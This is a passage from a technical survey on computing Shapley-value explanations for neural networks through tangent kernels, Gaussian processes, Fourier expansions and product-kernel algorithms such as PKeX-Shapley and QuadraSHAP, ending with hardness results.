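$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big),$$

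where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each training example moves the output at $x$ in proportion to its own current error and its similarity to $x$. If the kernel never changed, all these movements would add up to

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),$$

where $f_0$ is the network before training. Apart from $f_0$, this is a kernel model with fixed weights.

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given suitably scaled random initial weights and small training steps. Each parameter then moves so little that the gradients hardly change, a regime researchers call lazy training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes this limiting kernel from the empirical one, which depends on a finite network's current parameters.

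A second kernel describes wide networks before training. Each output is then a sum of many random contributions, so the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the layers widen. The random network thus becomes a Gaussian process, with a covariance that one can compute layer by layer:

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(U)\,\sigma(V)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and biases, and $U$ and $V$ are Gaussian variables whose covariances come from the previous layer. This kernel describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary across random starts, while the tangent kernel describes how training changes those outputs. In the lazy limit, the trained outputs are linear functions of the initial ones, so they also form a Gaussian process across random starts.

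Proofs that a finite network is close to a kernel model require enormous widths. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) contains a computer-checked theorem for networks with one hidden layer, but its conditions require $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ neurons even on small examples. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller network could still be close to a kernel model, though experiments are needed to check this.

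### How closely a tangent-kernel surrogate matches a network

Computing the kernel from the trained network avoids the question of whether it stayed fixed during training. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for image and text classifiers in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They summed the gradient inner products over the classes and rescaled the result so that each input's similarity to itself is 1. They then trained a linear classifier on these similarities, using the same labels as the original network.

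To compare the surrogate with the network, they ranked test examples by each model's probability for the correct class and calculated Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of example pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Network | Task | Kendall's $\tau$ | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Clothing images, two classes | 0.882 | −2.2 |
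| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.786 | −0.29 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.776 | −0.28 |
| BERT-base | Grammatical acceptability | 0.78 | −0.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.700 | −0.4 |

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.70 means that the models order 85% of pairs the same way, and 0.88 means 94%. This is strong agreement, but Shapley values depend on the outputs themselves, not only their order. Suppose a two-feature model has the values $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=3$, $v(\{2\})=2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$ with a single background point. Feature 2 then has a Shapley value of 0. A surrogate that outputs the cube of each number preserves the order but gives feature 2 a Shapley value of −9. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about image models, where smoothing a network makes its explanations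 simpler but less faithful to the original network.

A surrogate for Shapley values should therefore learn the network's outputs instead of the training labels, and its error should be measured in the output's units. Engel and colleagues found an invertible function that maps each surrogate's outputs closely onto BERT's. But applying a nonlinear function to a kernel model generally gives a function outside the RKHS, so the closed form no longer applies.

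The full kernel is also slow to compute, taking 389 hours for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT on one graphics processor. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions cut these times to 67 and 22 minutes. $\tau$ fell only slightly, to 0.74 for ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.80 for BERT.

### How far the kernel moves during training

Engel and colleagues had to use the trained network's kernel because the initial one is usually a poor guide to the trained network. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the change in the kernel during training was enough to explain why networks outperform their initial kernels, and that the kernel kept improving through most of training. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found that the infinite-width limit does not predict the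 behaviour of wide practical networks in the several domains they tested.

How much the kernel changes depends on the network's design. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) compared initial weights of different sizes in experiments on handwritten digits. Large weights amplify small differences between inputs from layer to layer. The kernel changed substantially with large weights, especially in deeper networks, whereas with small weights it changed little at any depth. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) connects these results to theory, which shows that the kernel can also change greatly at weight sizes between these two regimes if the network's depth is comparable to its width.

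Newer work mostly confirms that the kernel changes during training. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) tracked the kernel's alignment with the training labels, which is high when the kernel gives inputs with the same label high similarity. Alignment rose in a four-layer network and a small vision transformer, both trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it rose further with larger learning rates. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports opposing evidence from a vision transformer followed for 800 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its kernel on ten training images settled within about 200 epochs and barely changed afterwards.

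These results are compatible because a network's kernel can change a lot early in training and then settle. After that, the network changes approximately as a kernel model would. But the starting function $f_0$ for this later phase is a partly trained network, which needs its own explanation.

Fine-tuning should be the best case for this approach, since it usually changes a pretrained network's parameters only slightly. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel remains stable for sufficiently wide pretrained transformers. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encouraged this behaviour by penalising distance from the pretrained parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, and measured the gap between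 its outputs and those of its linearised counterpart, which uses a fixed tangent kernel.

| Task | Penalty strength | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| Film-review sentiment | 0 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Film-review sentiment | 10 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
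| Film-review sentiment | 50 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 reduced the gap by only 24% on one task and 17% on the other, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the sentiment task, a weak penalty of 0.1 widened the gap to 3.40. Even at a penalty of 10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' sentiment predictions was 0.43. If that is an average per review, it is roughly the difference between one model giving a 95% probability and the other 55%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use the linearised model to predict which layers are worth fine-tuning, and it may still help with that, but it is too inaccurate to replace the network in an explanation.

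### A network in its own tangent space

A finished network with a linear output layer belongs to the RKHS of its own tangent kernel, however it was trained. Its output is $\sum_j a_jh_j(x)+b$, where the $h_j(x)$ are the values in the last hidden layer. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $h_j(x)$, and with respect to $b$ it is 1. The output is therefore the inner product of its gradient with respect to all the parameters and a fixed vector, which contains the output layer's parameters and zeros elsewhere. The network's RKHS norm is at most the length of that vector.

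This gives the network the finite norm it lacks in a Gaussian RKHS, but the robustness guarantee is weak. For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, with an output weight of 1 and no output bias, the gradient is zero when the sum inside the ReLU is just below zero. When the sum is just above zero, the gradient is approximately $(x_1,x_2,1,0)$, whose length is at least 1. Two almost identical inputs on either side of the kink therefore have representers at least 1 apart, even though the network's outputs are nearly equal. The earlier Lipschitz bound does not have this problem.

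Even a network in the RKHS equals a weighted sum of kernels at its training points only if it lies in the subspace that those kernels span, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) point out in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. For a single output of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, that subspace has at most 50,000 dimensions, one per training image, while the full space may have far more because the network has about 11 million parameters. For networks outside the subspace, Tsai and colleagues fit the closest kernel model by regression on the network's outputs.

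### What RKHS-SHAP would do with the surrogate

Suppose we have an accurate kernel surrogate, $g(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\Theta(x,x_i)$. RKHS-SHAP's fast version requires a product kernel, and the tangent kernel is generally not one. For any product kernel, splitting $k(x,x)$ into its factors gives

$$k\big((1,1),(1,1)\big)\,k\big((0,0),(0,0)\big)=k\big((1,0),(1,0)\big)\,k\big((0,1),(0,1)\big).$$

For the one-unit network, the left side is zero because the unit is inactive at $(0,0)$. On the right, each gradient has a squared length of $1+1+0.25=2.25$, so the product is about 5.06 and the kernel fails the test.

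That leaves the version for general kernels, which estimates the observational value as $\sum_j\beta_j(x_S)\,g(x_j)$. The embedding weights $\beta_j$ require a kernel on the known features alone, but a tangent kernel, like the network, accepts only complete inputs. We would have to choose a different kernel for the weights, such as a Gaussian. The surrogate would then supply only the outputs $g(x_j)$ at the background points, and we can get the exact outputs $f(x_j)$ by running the network once on each point.

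If we use the network's exact outputs, the tangent kernel disappears from the calculation. This leaves the earlier estimator, which applies embedding weights directly to the network's outputs on real data. Using a surrogate's outputs instead can only add error. If they are off by up to $\varepsilon$ at the background points, the coalition value changes by up to $\varepsilon\sum_j|\beta_j|$, so a surrogate that matches the network exactly at those points gives the same result.

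The kernel rewrite does not help with interventional values either, because without a product kernel the surrogate has to be evaluated on every hybrid input. Each evaluation needs a gradient of the network, which takes longer to compute than the network's output.

### Why path kernels do not help

The tangent kernel may move during training, but one can add up its effects at every moment. Engel and colleagues credit Domingos (2020) and Bell and colleagues (2023) with showing that networks trained by gradient descent are equivalent to kernel machines of this type. Integrating the training equation gives

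$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,e_i(t)\,dt,\qquad e_i(t)=y_i-f_t(x_i).$$

The path kernel is the integral of $\Theta_t(x,x_i)$ over training. To write the network as a sum of path kernels, one must take the error $e_i(t)$ out of the integral and replace it with an average that is weighted by $\Theta_t(x,x_i)$ and therefore depends on $x$.

For example, suppose a training example has an error of 3 in the first half of training and 1 in the second. Its coefficient is proportional to 3 for an input that resembles it only in the first half, and to 1 for an input that resembles it only in the second half. An ordinary kernel model would use the same coefficient for both inputs.

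This formula therefore does not give the fixed weights $\alpha$ that define an element of the RKHS. RKHS-SHAP needs fixed weights because it moves them outside the average over absent features, which it can't do if they change with each hybrid input. One could instead treat every training step as a separate kernel model with fixed weights and add their Shapley values, but this would require gradients from thousands of versions of the network to reconstruct outputs that the final version gives directly.

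### Attributing predictions to examples instead of features

Most explanations based on tangent kernels attribute a prediction to training examples rather than to features. In a kernel model, each term $\alpha_ik(x,x_i)$ is the contribution of one training example to the prediction. Tsai and colleagues call explanations of this form generalized representers and prove that no other form satisfies a set of axioms. One axiom requires that a training example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other. Another, efficiency, requires the contributions of the examples to add up to the prediction, much as Shapley values divide a prediction among features.

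For the two-point Gaussian kernel model from earlier, explanations by training example and by feature are both correct, but neither can replace the other. The model has training points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with weights 10 and 20, and its output at $(0,0)$ is 17.4. The first training example contributes 10 to that output and the second contributes 7.4. The average output on the two points is 20.5, so by symmetry each feature has a Shapley value of about −1.6.

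Attribution to training examples can help detect altered images. Engel and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the images had a yellow square and a false label. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had been altered. With the tangent kernel as the measure of similarity, this method caught every test image with a square, with 99.99% precision. But the result doesn't show whether the kernel would give accurate Shapley values for pixels.

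### Gaussian processes and random Shapley values

The kernel view is more useful for estimating how much explanations would vary across networks. *Explaining the Uncertain* introduces GP-SHAP, the Gaussian-process version of RKHS-SHAP, which treats the model $f$ as random, with a mean function $\tilde m$ and a covariance function $\tilde k$ learned from data. Each coalition value is an average of $f$, so it is also random, and the Shapley values divide a random payoff. Chau and colleagues prove that the usual formula is still the only one that satisfies Shapley's axioms when they are adapted to random payoffs.

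Because averages and weighted sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian, the Shapley values have a joint Gaussian distribution:

$$\phi\sim\mathcal N\big(A\,\mathbb E[\mathbf v],\;A\,\mathbb V[\mathbf v]\,A^\top\big).$$

Here $\mathbf v$ lists the random coalition values, and $A$ is the matrix that turns coalition values into Shapley values in the KernelSHAP regression. The variances of the Shapley values depend on the covariances of the coalition values as well as their variances. Suppose a two-feature game has $v(\varnothing)=0$ and its other three coalitions share one random value with variance 1. Each Shapley value is half of that value, so its variance is 1/4. Applying the Shapley formula to the variances would instead give 1/2.

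In tests on Californian house prices, GP-SHAP's uncertainty varied by feature. BayesSHAP, an older method that measures the error from sampling coalitions, gave every feature about the same uncertainty. BayesGP-SHAP combines both sources of uncertainty. In one patient's tumour diagnosis, it gave two measurements similar average contributions but one of them had much more uncertainty.

For a network approximated by a Gaussian process, GP-SHAP needs only the process's mean and covariance at the background points and a separately chosen kernel for the embedding weights. The tangent kernel does not have to be a product kernel. The covariance affects how much an attribution varies. In the earlier worked example, $\phi_1$ weights three network outputs by 0.5, 0.149 and −0.649. If the outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\phi_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.083. If they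 always rise and fall by the same amount, $\phi_1$ doesn't vary, because the weights sum to zero.

In the lazy limit, this distribution would describe the Shapley values of networks trained on the same data from different random starts, without the need to train any of them. It would not explain why a particular deployed model rejected an application. That model's outputs are known exactly, and the explanation requires its own Shapley values. The distribution could help a researcher judge whether an explanation would hold after retraining, but only if the networks are close enough to the limit. Training a small ensemble and using its output covariances, as suggested earlier, avoids that assumption.

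### Shapley values from a Fourier expansion

Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, approaches the infinite-width limit without fitting a surrogate kernel. His method requires each feature to have a finite number of possible values and treats the features as independent, so that their joint distribution is a product measure. A model $h$ can then be written as a sum of products:

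$$h(x)=\sum_k\hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x),\qquad \Psi_k(x)=\prod_j\psi_{j,k_j}(x_j).$$

Each index $k$ selects one function per feature. The choice $k_j=0$ selects the constant 1, and every other choice selects a function with an average of zero. The number of non-constant factors, $d(k)$, is the term's interaction order. If any feature in a term is absent, its factor averages to zero and the whole term disappears. A term therefore contributes only when all its features are known, so they share the contribution equally:

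$$\phi_i(h;x)=\sum_{k:\,k_i\ne0}\frac{\hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x)}{d(k)}.$$

For example, let $h(x)=x_1x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With $\psi(0)=-1$ and $\psi(1)=1$, the expansion is

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big(1+\psi(x_1)+\psi(x_2)+\psi(x_1)\psi(x_2)\big).$$

At $(1,1)$, feature 1 gets 1/4 from its own term and half of the 1/4 from the interaction, totaling 3/8. PolySHAP divides interactions the same way, but its terms are products of variables that indicate whether each feature is known.

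The formula is fast if a few terms describe the model well. Let $h_{\mathcal T}$ be the approximation that keeps only the terms in a set $\mathcal T$. The resulting error is at most

$$|\phi_i(h;x)-\phi_i(h_{\mathcal T};x)|\le\Big(\sum_{k\notin\mathcal T}w_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\|h-h_{\mathcal T}\|,$$

where $w_k=|\Psi_k(x)|/d(k)$ if the term includes feature $i$ and zero otherwise, and the norm is the root-mean-square difference over all inputs. In the example, dropping the interaction changes $\phi_1$ by 1/8, and the bound is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14$, exactly the same.

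Morales's Theorem 3.8 applies this bound to a random network $h_N$ of finite width and its Gaussian-process limit $h$:

$$\mathbb E\,|\phi_i(h_N;x)-\phi_i(h_{N,\mathcal T};x)|\le\Big(\sum_{k\notin\mathcal T}w_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\big(\mathbb E\|h-h_{\mathcal T}\|+\varepsilon_N\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is a Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the finite and infinite networks' outputs. The paper's abstract states that the finite network's Shapley values converge to those of the limit, but both Shapley values on the left belong to the finite network. The theorem bounds the error from dropping terms and doesn't give the rate at which $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks with width.

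A direct comparison does follow from the same argument. Pair each finite network with a draw from the limit so that their outputs are as close as possible, and apply the first bound to their difference with no terms kept. This gives

$$\mathbb E\,|\phi_i(h_N;x)-\phi_i(h;x)|\le\Big(\sum_kw_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\varepsilon_N.$$

The factor in front grows quickly with the number of features. For equally likely binary features, it is about 3.8 with nine features and 1,600 with thirty, because an average over all inputs only weakly constrains the value at any single input. The argument fails for continuous features because the full coalition's value is the model's output at a single point, and a small root-mean-square difference places no limit on the difference there. An appendix that extends the result to continuous features does not account for this.

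The choice of limit is a larger problem in practice. Morales applies the theorem to a trained network, but his Gaussian process describes untrained networks, whose outputs average zero. Widening a trained network does not bring it closer to that distribution, so $\varepsilon_N$ need not shrink. He also suggests replacing the covariance with the tangent kernel, but the tangent kernel is not the covariance of a trained network's outputs. The process formed by lazily trained networks would be a better limit, and the direct comparison above would apply to it unchanged.

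The paper's only experiment used medical records from 4,795 patients, 229 of whom had had a stroke. Morales grouped age, glucose level and body-mass index into ranges, trained a network with three hidden layers, and approximated its log-odds with interactions of up to three features. The average sizes of the resulting Shapley values were mostly close to KernelSHAP's in each of eight age groups. The two methods differed most in the youngest group, where the Fourier method ranked type of work eighth and KernelSHAP ranked it second.

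The independence assumption is questionable for these data. The youngest group covers ages 2 to 15, and a product measure can pair a ten-year-old with a history of marriage. According to the paper's text, marital status mattered most in the younger groups because it stood in for age, and medical factors overtook it from age 37. But the paper's tables rank marital status first in all eight groups under both methods.

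Once the expansion was built, the Fourier method took 1 to 3 milliseconds per age group, compared with 8 to 10 minutes for KernelSHAP. These times exclude building the expansion, which matters less as the number of explanations grows. The experiment used only one network width, so it tests the truncated expansion but not the infinite-width theorem.

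## Why are exact Shapley values possible for product kernels and not for networks in general?

An exact Shapley value is a sum over exponentially many coalitions of features. If a model is a sum of products with one factor per feature, as a product-kernel model is, algebra reduces the computation to roughly the square of the number of features. Neural networks generally lack this form, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast exact method works for all of them.

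### Setting a kernel factor to one

PKeX-Shapley, the exact algorithm behind the earlier test of sampling error, removes a feature by changing the kernel instead of filling in values. Mohammadi and colleagues start from a product-kernel model,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\prod_{j=1}^d k_j(x_j,x_{i,j}),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is feature $j$ of training point $i$. For each absent feature, they replace the factor $k_j$ with 1:

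$$v_x(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\prod_{j\in S}k_j(x_j,x_{i,j}).$$

This neutral-factor value function requires no background data and no conditional distribution. When feature $j$ joins a coalition, each training point's term gains one more factor, so the marginal contribution factorises too:

$$v_x(S\cup\{j\})-v_x(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\big(k_j(x_j,x_{i,j})-1\big)\prod_{l\in S}k_l(x_l,x_{i,l}).$$

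A case with three features is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the model has one training point with weight 1, and the kernel factors at the explained input are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The empty coalition has the value 1 and the full one has $0.9\times0.5\times0.2=0.09$. Feature 1 can join four coalitions, whose values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Each time it multiplies the value by 0.9, so the change is −0.1 times the coalition's value. With three features, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. This gives

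$$\phi_1=-0.1\Big(\frac13+\frac{0.5+0.2}{6}+\frac{0.5\times0.2}{3}\Big)\approx-0.048.$$

The same steps give about −0.288 for feature 2 and −0.573 for feature 3. Before rounding, the three values add up to −0.91, the full change from 1 to 0.09.

The calculation never uses the coalitions' values one by one. It needs only their total for each size, here 1, 0.7 and 0.1. These totals are elementary symmetric polynomials, written $e_q$, which add up all products of $q$ different factors. They are also the coefficients in

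$$(1+0.5s)(1+0.2s)=1+0.7s+0.1s^2.$$

Multiplying out such brackets one at a time takes about $d^2$ steps. PKeX-Shapley stores the products for the features before $j$ and for those after $j$, then combines them to get the product without feature $j$. Computing all $d$ Shapley values takes time of order $d^2n$. With 50 features and 1,000 training points, $d^2n$ is 2.5 million, while there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions.

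The way the coefficients are computed affects numerical accuracy. Some fast algorithms for decision trees recover the same coefficients by evaluating the polynomial at chosen points and solving for them. This works because the degree is small, but for product kernels the degree is $d-1$. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the error in the sum of the computed Shapley values. With 50 features, the error was less than $10^{-12}$ for PKeX-Shapley, about 0.01 for one interpolation method, and $3\times10^{10}$ for another. PKeX-Shapley's error stayed near $10^{-12}$ even with 1,000 features.

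They also simulated three tasks with 50 features, 17 of which affected the label, and counted how many of the 17 each method ranked at the top. PKeX-Shapley matched or beat the other methods. RKHS-SHAP and two sampling methods became less accurate as the target function became more complex. These methods sampled coalitions and also used a different value function, so the test does not show which of the two caused the difference in accuracy.

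### What the neutral factor means

For a Gaussian kernel, a factor of 1 means that the explained input exactly matches a training point on that feature. Removing the feature therefore treats its value as matching every training point at once, which no actual value can do.

In the earlier two-point model, with weights 10 and 20 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the empty coalition has the value $10+20=30$, but the model's largest possible output is about 24.5. At the input $(0,0)$, where the output is 17.4, each feature has a neutral-factor Shapley value of −6.3 and an interventional value of −1.6. Both are exact, but the interventional values measure the change from the average output of 20.5, while the neutral-factor values measure the change from 30, which the model cannot output.

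The neutral-factor values can also differ between two ways of writing the same model. With one training point of weight 1 and two kernel factors of 0.5, the output is 0.25 and each feature has a Shapley value of −0.375. Doubling the first kernel everywhere and halving the weight leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the first factor is now 1, so feature 1 gets a value of 0 and feature 2 gets −0.25. The convention that $k_j(x_j,x_j)=1$ fixes the scale for Gaussian kernels, but other kernels may have no natural scale. Interventional and observational values would not change, because they depend on the model only through its outputs.

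This dependence on the kernel expansion also prevents PKeX-Shapley from extending to networks. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$ has no factor for feature 1 to replace with 1. Deleting $x_1$ from the sum only sets the feature to zero, which gives an ordinary interventional value with one background point, and the remaining expression still does not split into factors. The paper's conclusion names the restriction to product kernels as the method's main limitation and suggests that some such restriction is largely unavoidable for tractable computation.

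Neutral removal may be more natural for statistics built from kernels, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the mean embeddings of two samples. Mohammadi and colleagues divided this statistic among 20 variables, ten with the same distribution in both samples and ten with different ones. The variables that differed received positive values, as hoped, but the others received negative values instead of zero, because each extra factor below 1 shrinks the similarities and therefore the measured distance.

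For a Gaussian process, PKeX-Shapley gives the Shapley values of the mean prediction but not their variances. In 2026, an overlapping group of researchers published a method for functional-ANOVA Gaussian processes, whose kernels split a function into orthogonal components, one for each subset of features. According to the PKeX-Shapley paper, this orthogonality, which product kernels generally lack, allows the exact means, variances and covariances of the Shapley values to be computed in polynomial time. But functional-ANOVA kernels are more restrictive and often harder to train, and computing one Shapley value with this method takes as long as computing all of them with PKeX-Shapley.

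### An integral in place of the coalition sum

QuadraSHAP, which Mohammadi and colleagues posted in May 2026 and revised in September, computes the same sum in another way. It begins with a product game, $v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}u_j$. Include each feature other than $i$ in the coalition independently with probability $t$. An included feature contributes $u_j$ and an excluded one contributes 1, so its expected factor is $1-t+tu_j$. Because the choices are independent, the expected product is the product of these expected factors. Averaging over all $t$ between 0 and 1 gives exactly the Shapley weights:

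$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+tu_j)\,dt.$$

For feature 1 in the three-feature example, the integrand is $(1-0.5t)(1-0.8t)$. Its integral is 0.4833, and multiplying by −0.1 gives −0.048 again.

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so it can be integrated exactly with Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This method replaces the integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at a few chosen points, called nodes. With $m$ nodes, it is exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$, so $d$ features need only $d/2$ nodes, rounded up. In the example, two nodes at $t=0.211$ and $t=0.789$ give values of 0.743 and 0.224, whose average is 0.4833. A single node at $t=0.5$ gives 0.45, which is 7% too low.

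Even $d/2$ nodes can be too many when $d$ is in the hundreds of thousands. QuadraSHAP therefore includes a certificate, which calculates from the factors how many nodes are enough for a chosen accuracy. The error is at most

$$|u_i-1|\;\prod_{j\ne i}\max(1,|u_j|)\;B(m,\Lambda_i),\qquad \Lambda_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{|1-u_j|}{\max(1,|u_j|)},$$

where $B$ is an explicit function that falls rapidly as $m$ grows. The quantity $\Lambda_i$ measures how far the other factors are from 1. It can be small even with many features if most of them barely change the product. When $m$ is well below $\Lambda_i$, the number of nodes needed grows only with the square root of $\Lambda_i$.

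In tests with 1,000 features and an error limit of $10^{-6}$, exact quadrature would have used 500 nodes. The certificate required a median of 4 nodes for Gaussian kernel ridge regression, 24 for Poisson regression, 30 for naive Bayes and 43 for logistic regression. The kernel number is low partly because the lengthscale grew with the number of features, which kept $\Lambda_i$ near 2. But even if $\Lambda_i$ were 999, the maximum for positive factors, about 60 nodes would be enough for a game whose values are around one.

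At each node, the products for different features differ by only one factor. QuadraSHAP computes the full product once and then divides out one factor for each feature, so the work is of order $dm$ per product. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying thousands of factors because the multiplication could produce numbers too large or too small for the computer to store.

With 1,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, compared with 79 seconds for PKeX-Shapley. The PKeX-Shapley paper reports 2.65 seconds for the same number of features, with a little over half as many training points. So much of the gap probably comes from the hardware or the code, although QuadraSHAP would still be much faster.

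### Interventional values for sums of products

QuadraSHAP can also compute interventional values, which do not depend on how one writes the model. Suppose a model is a sum of $p$ products, $f(x)=\sum_r c_r\prod_j u_{r,j}(x_j)$. In a hybrid input, each factor depends on either the explained point or the background point. With $N$ background points $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the interventional value is therefore

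$$v_x(S)=\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^N\sum_{r=1}^p c_r\prod_{j\in S}u_{r,j}(x_j)\prod_{j\notin S}u_{r,j}(z_{b,j}).$$

Each pair of a product and a background point is a small game of its own, and the same integral solves it, with the background factor in place of 1. Shapley values are additive, so adding the results gives the exact answer. This works for several familiar types of model:

| Model | Output explained | Factor for feature $j$ | Number of products |
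|---|---|---|---|
| Log-link regression | Expected count, rate or cost | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Cox survival model | Relative hazard | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Logistic regression | Odds | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | Odds | Ratio of the feature's likelihoods in the two classes | 1 |
| Product-kernel model | Prediction | $k_j(x_j,x_{i,j})$ | One per training point |
| Tree or rule ensemble | Prediction | Whether the feature passes the rule's tests | One per rule |

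Log-link regression can also use a smooth curve $s_j(x_j)$ in place of $\beta_jx_j$. In a tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, and only the features tested on that path count towards the degree, so a few nodes are enough even when the dataset has thousands of features.

For product kernels, this value function is the interventional estimate in RKHS-SHAP, so QuadraSHAP removes the need to sample coalitions. But 1,000 training points and 1,000 background points still produce a million products, so one explanation with 50 features and 25 nodes takes 1.25 billion factor evaluations.

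QuadraSHAP does not do the same for RKHS-SHAP's observational estimate, because the embedding weights come from a separate linear system for each coalition, and its solution does not split into one factor per feature. Nadaraya–Watson weights are closer to this form, since each unscaled weight is a product, but they are then divided by their sum, which also changes with the coalition.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the interventional version on Cox models, which predict the risk of an event such as death over time. The largest model used 396,065 measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes, from 383 patients with brain tumours. With 30 background patients, exact quadrature used 198,033 nodes and took 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics card. With an error limit of $10^{-6}$, quadrature used 41 to 53 nodes and took 0.36 seconds. The largest difference from the exact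 values was $1.75\times10^{-7}$. These times exclude constructing the quadrature rule, which is reusable.

These numbers show that the arithmetic works at a very large scale, but the model is simple. Its log hazard is a weighted sum of the features, so each interventional Shapley value for the log hazard is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Quadrature is necessary because the explanation is for the hazard, not its logarithm.

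One test used text classifiers with Gaussian kernels and 5,000 word features, which are closer to the models that RKHS-SHAP explains. With an error limit of $10^{-5}$, QuadraSHAP took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per text. KernelSHAP, with 1,000 sampled coalitions, took 3 to 20 seconds, and its typical largest error was 10% to 43% of the text's largest attribution. QuadraSHAP ran on a graphics card and KernelSHAP on an ordinary processor, so the difference in accuracy is more informative than the one in speed.

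### Which step fails for a network

The interventional value function is defined for any model, and so is the integral. Guillermo Owen's 1972 work on cooperative games contains the general form:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_t\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\,dt,$$

where each feature other than $i$ joins $S$ independently with probability $t$. The integrand is still a polynomial of degree $d-1$ at most, so $d/2$ nodes are enough for a neural network too.

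The integrand is hard to evaluate for a general network. With 20 features, the quadrature needs ten values of $t$, and each requires an average over 524,288 coalitions. In a product game, that average is a product of 19 numbers. For a general network, one has to run the model on the coalitions or estimate the average from a sample, so the integral alone does not reduce the computation.

The difference comes from how each model combines its features. An exponential turns a sum into a product, $e^{a+b}=e^ae^b$, so one can average separately over whether each feature is present. A sigmoid or ReLU of a sum does not split into a product this way.

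### What researchers have proved to be hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the model, the size of the distribution's description and the number of features.

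Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022) proved that computing the exact Shapley values of a logistic regression's predicted probability is #P-hard in general, even when the features are independent, as Mohammadi and colleagues report in the QuadraSHAP paper. Independence makes the interventional and observational values equal, so the result covers both. The difficulty depends on which output is explained. For the same logistic regression, the Shapley values are immediate on the log-odds scale and take polynomial time on the odds scale with a background sample.

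Computing exact Shapley values is at least as hard as computing the average prediction, because the values add up to the prediction minus that average (the efficiency property). Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the weights are so large that the sigmoid is almost a step function. The average is then nearly the share of feature subsets whose total weight exceeds a threshold. With weights in the proportions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a threshold of 12.5, six of the 16 subsets exceed it. Counting such subsets for arbitrary weights is #P-hard.

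A logistic regression is a neural network with a single sigmoid unit. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, point out that computing exact Shapley values is therefore already hard for one neuron with binary inputs.

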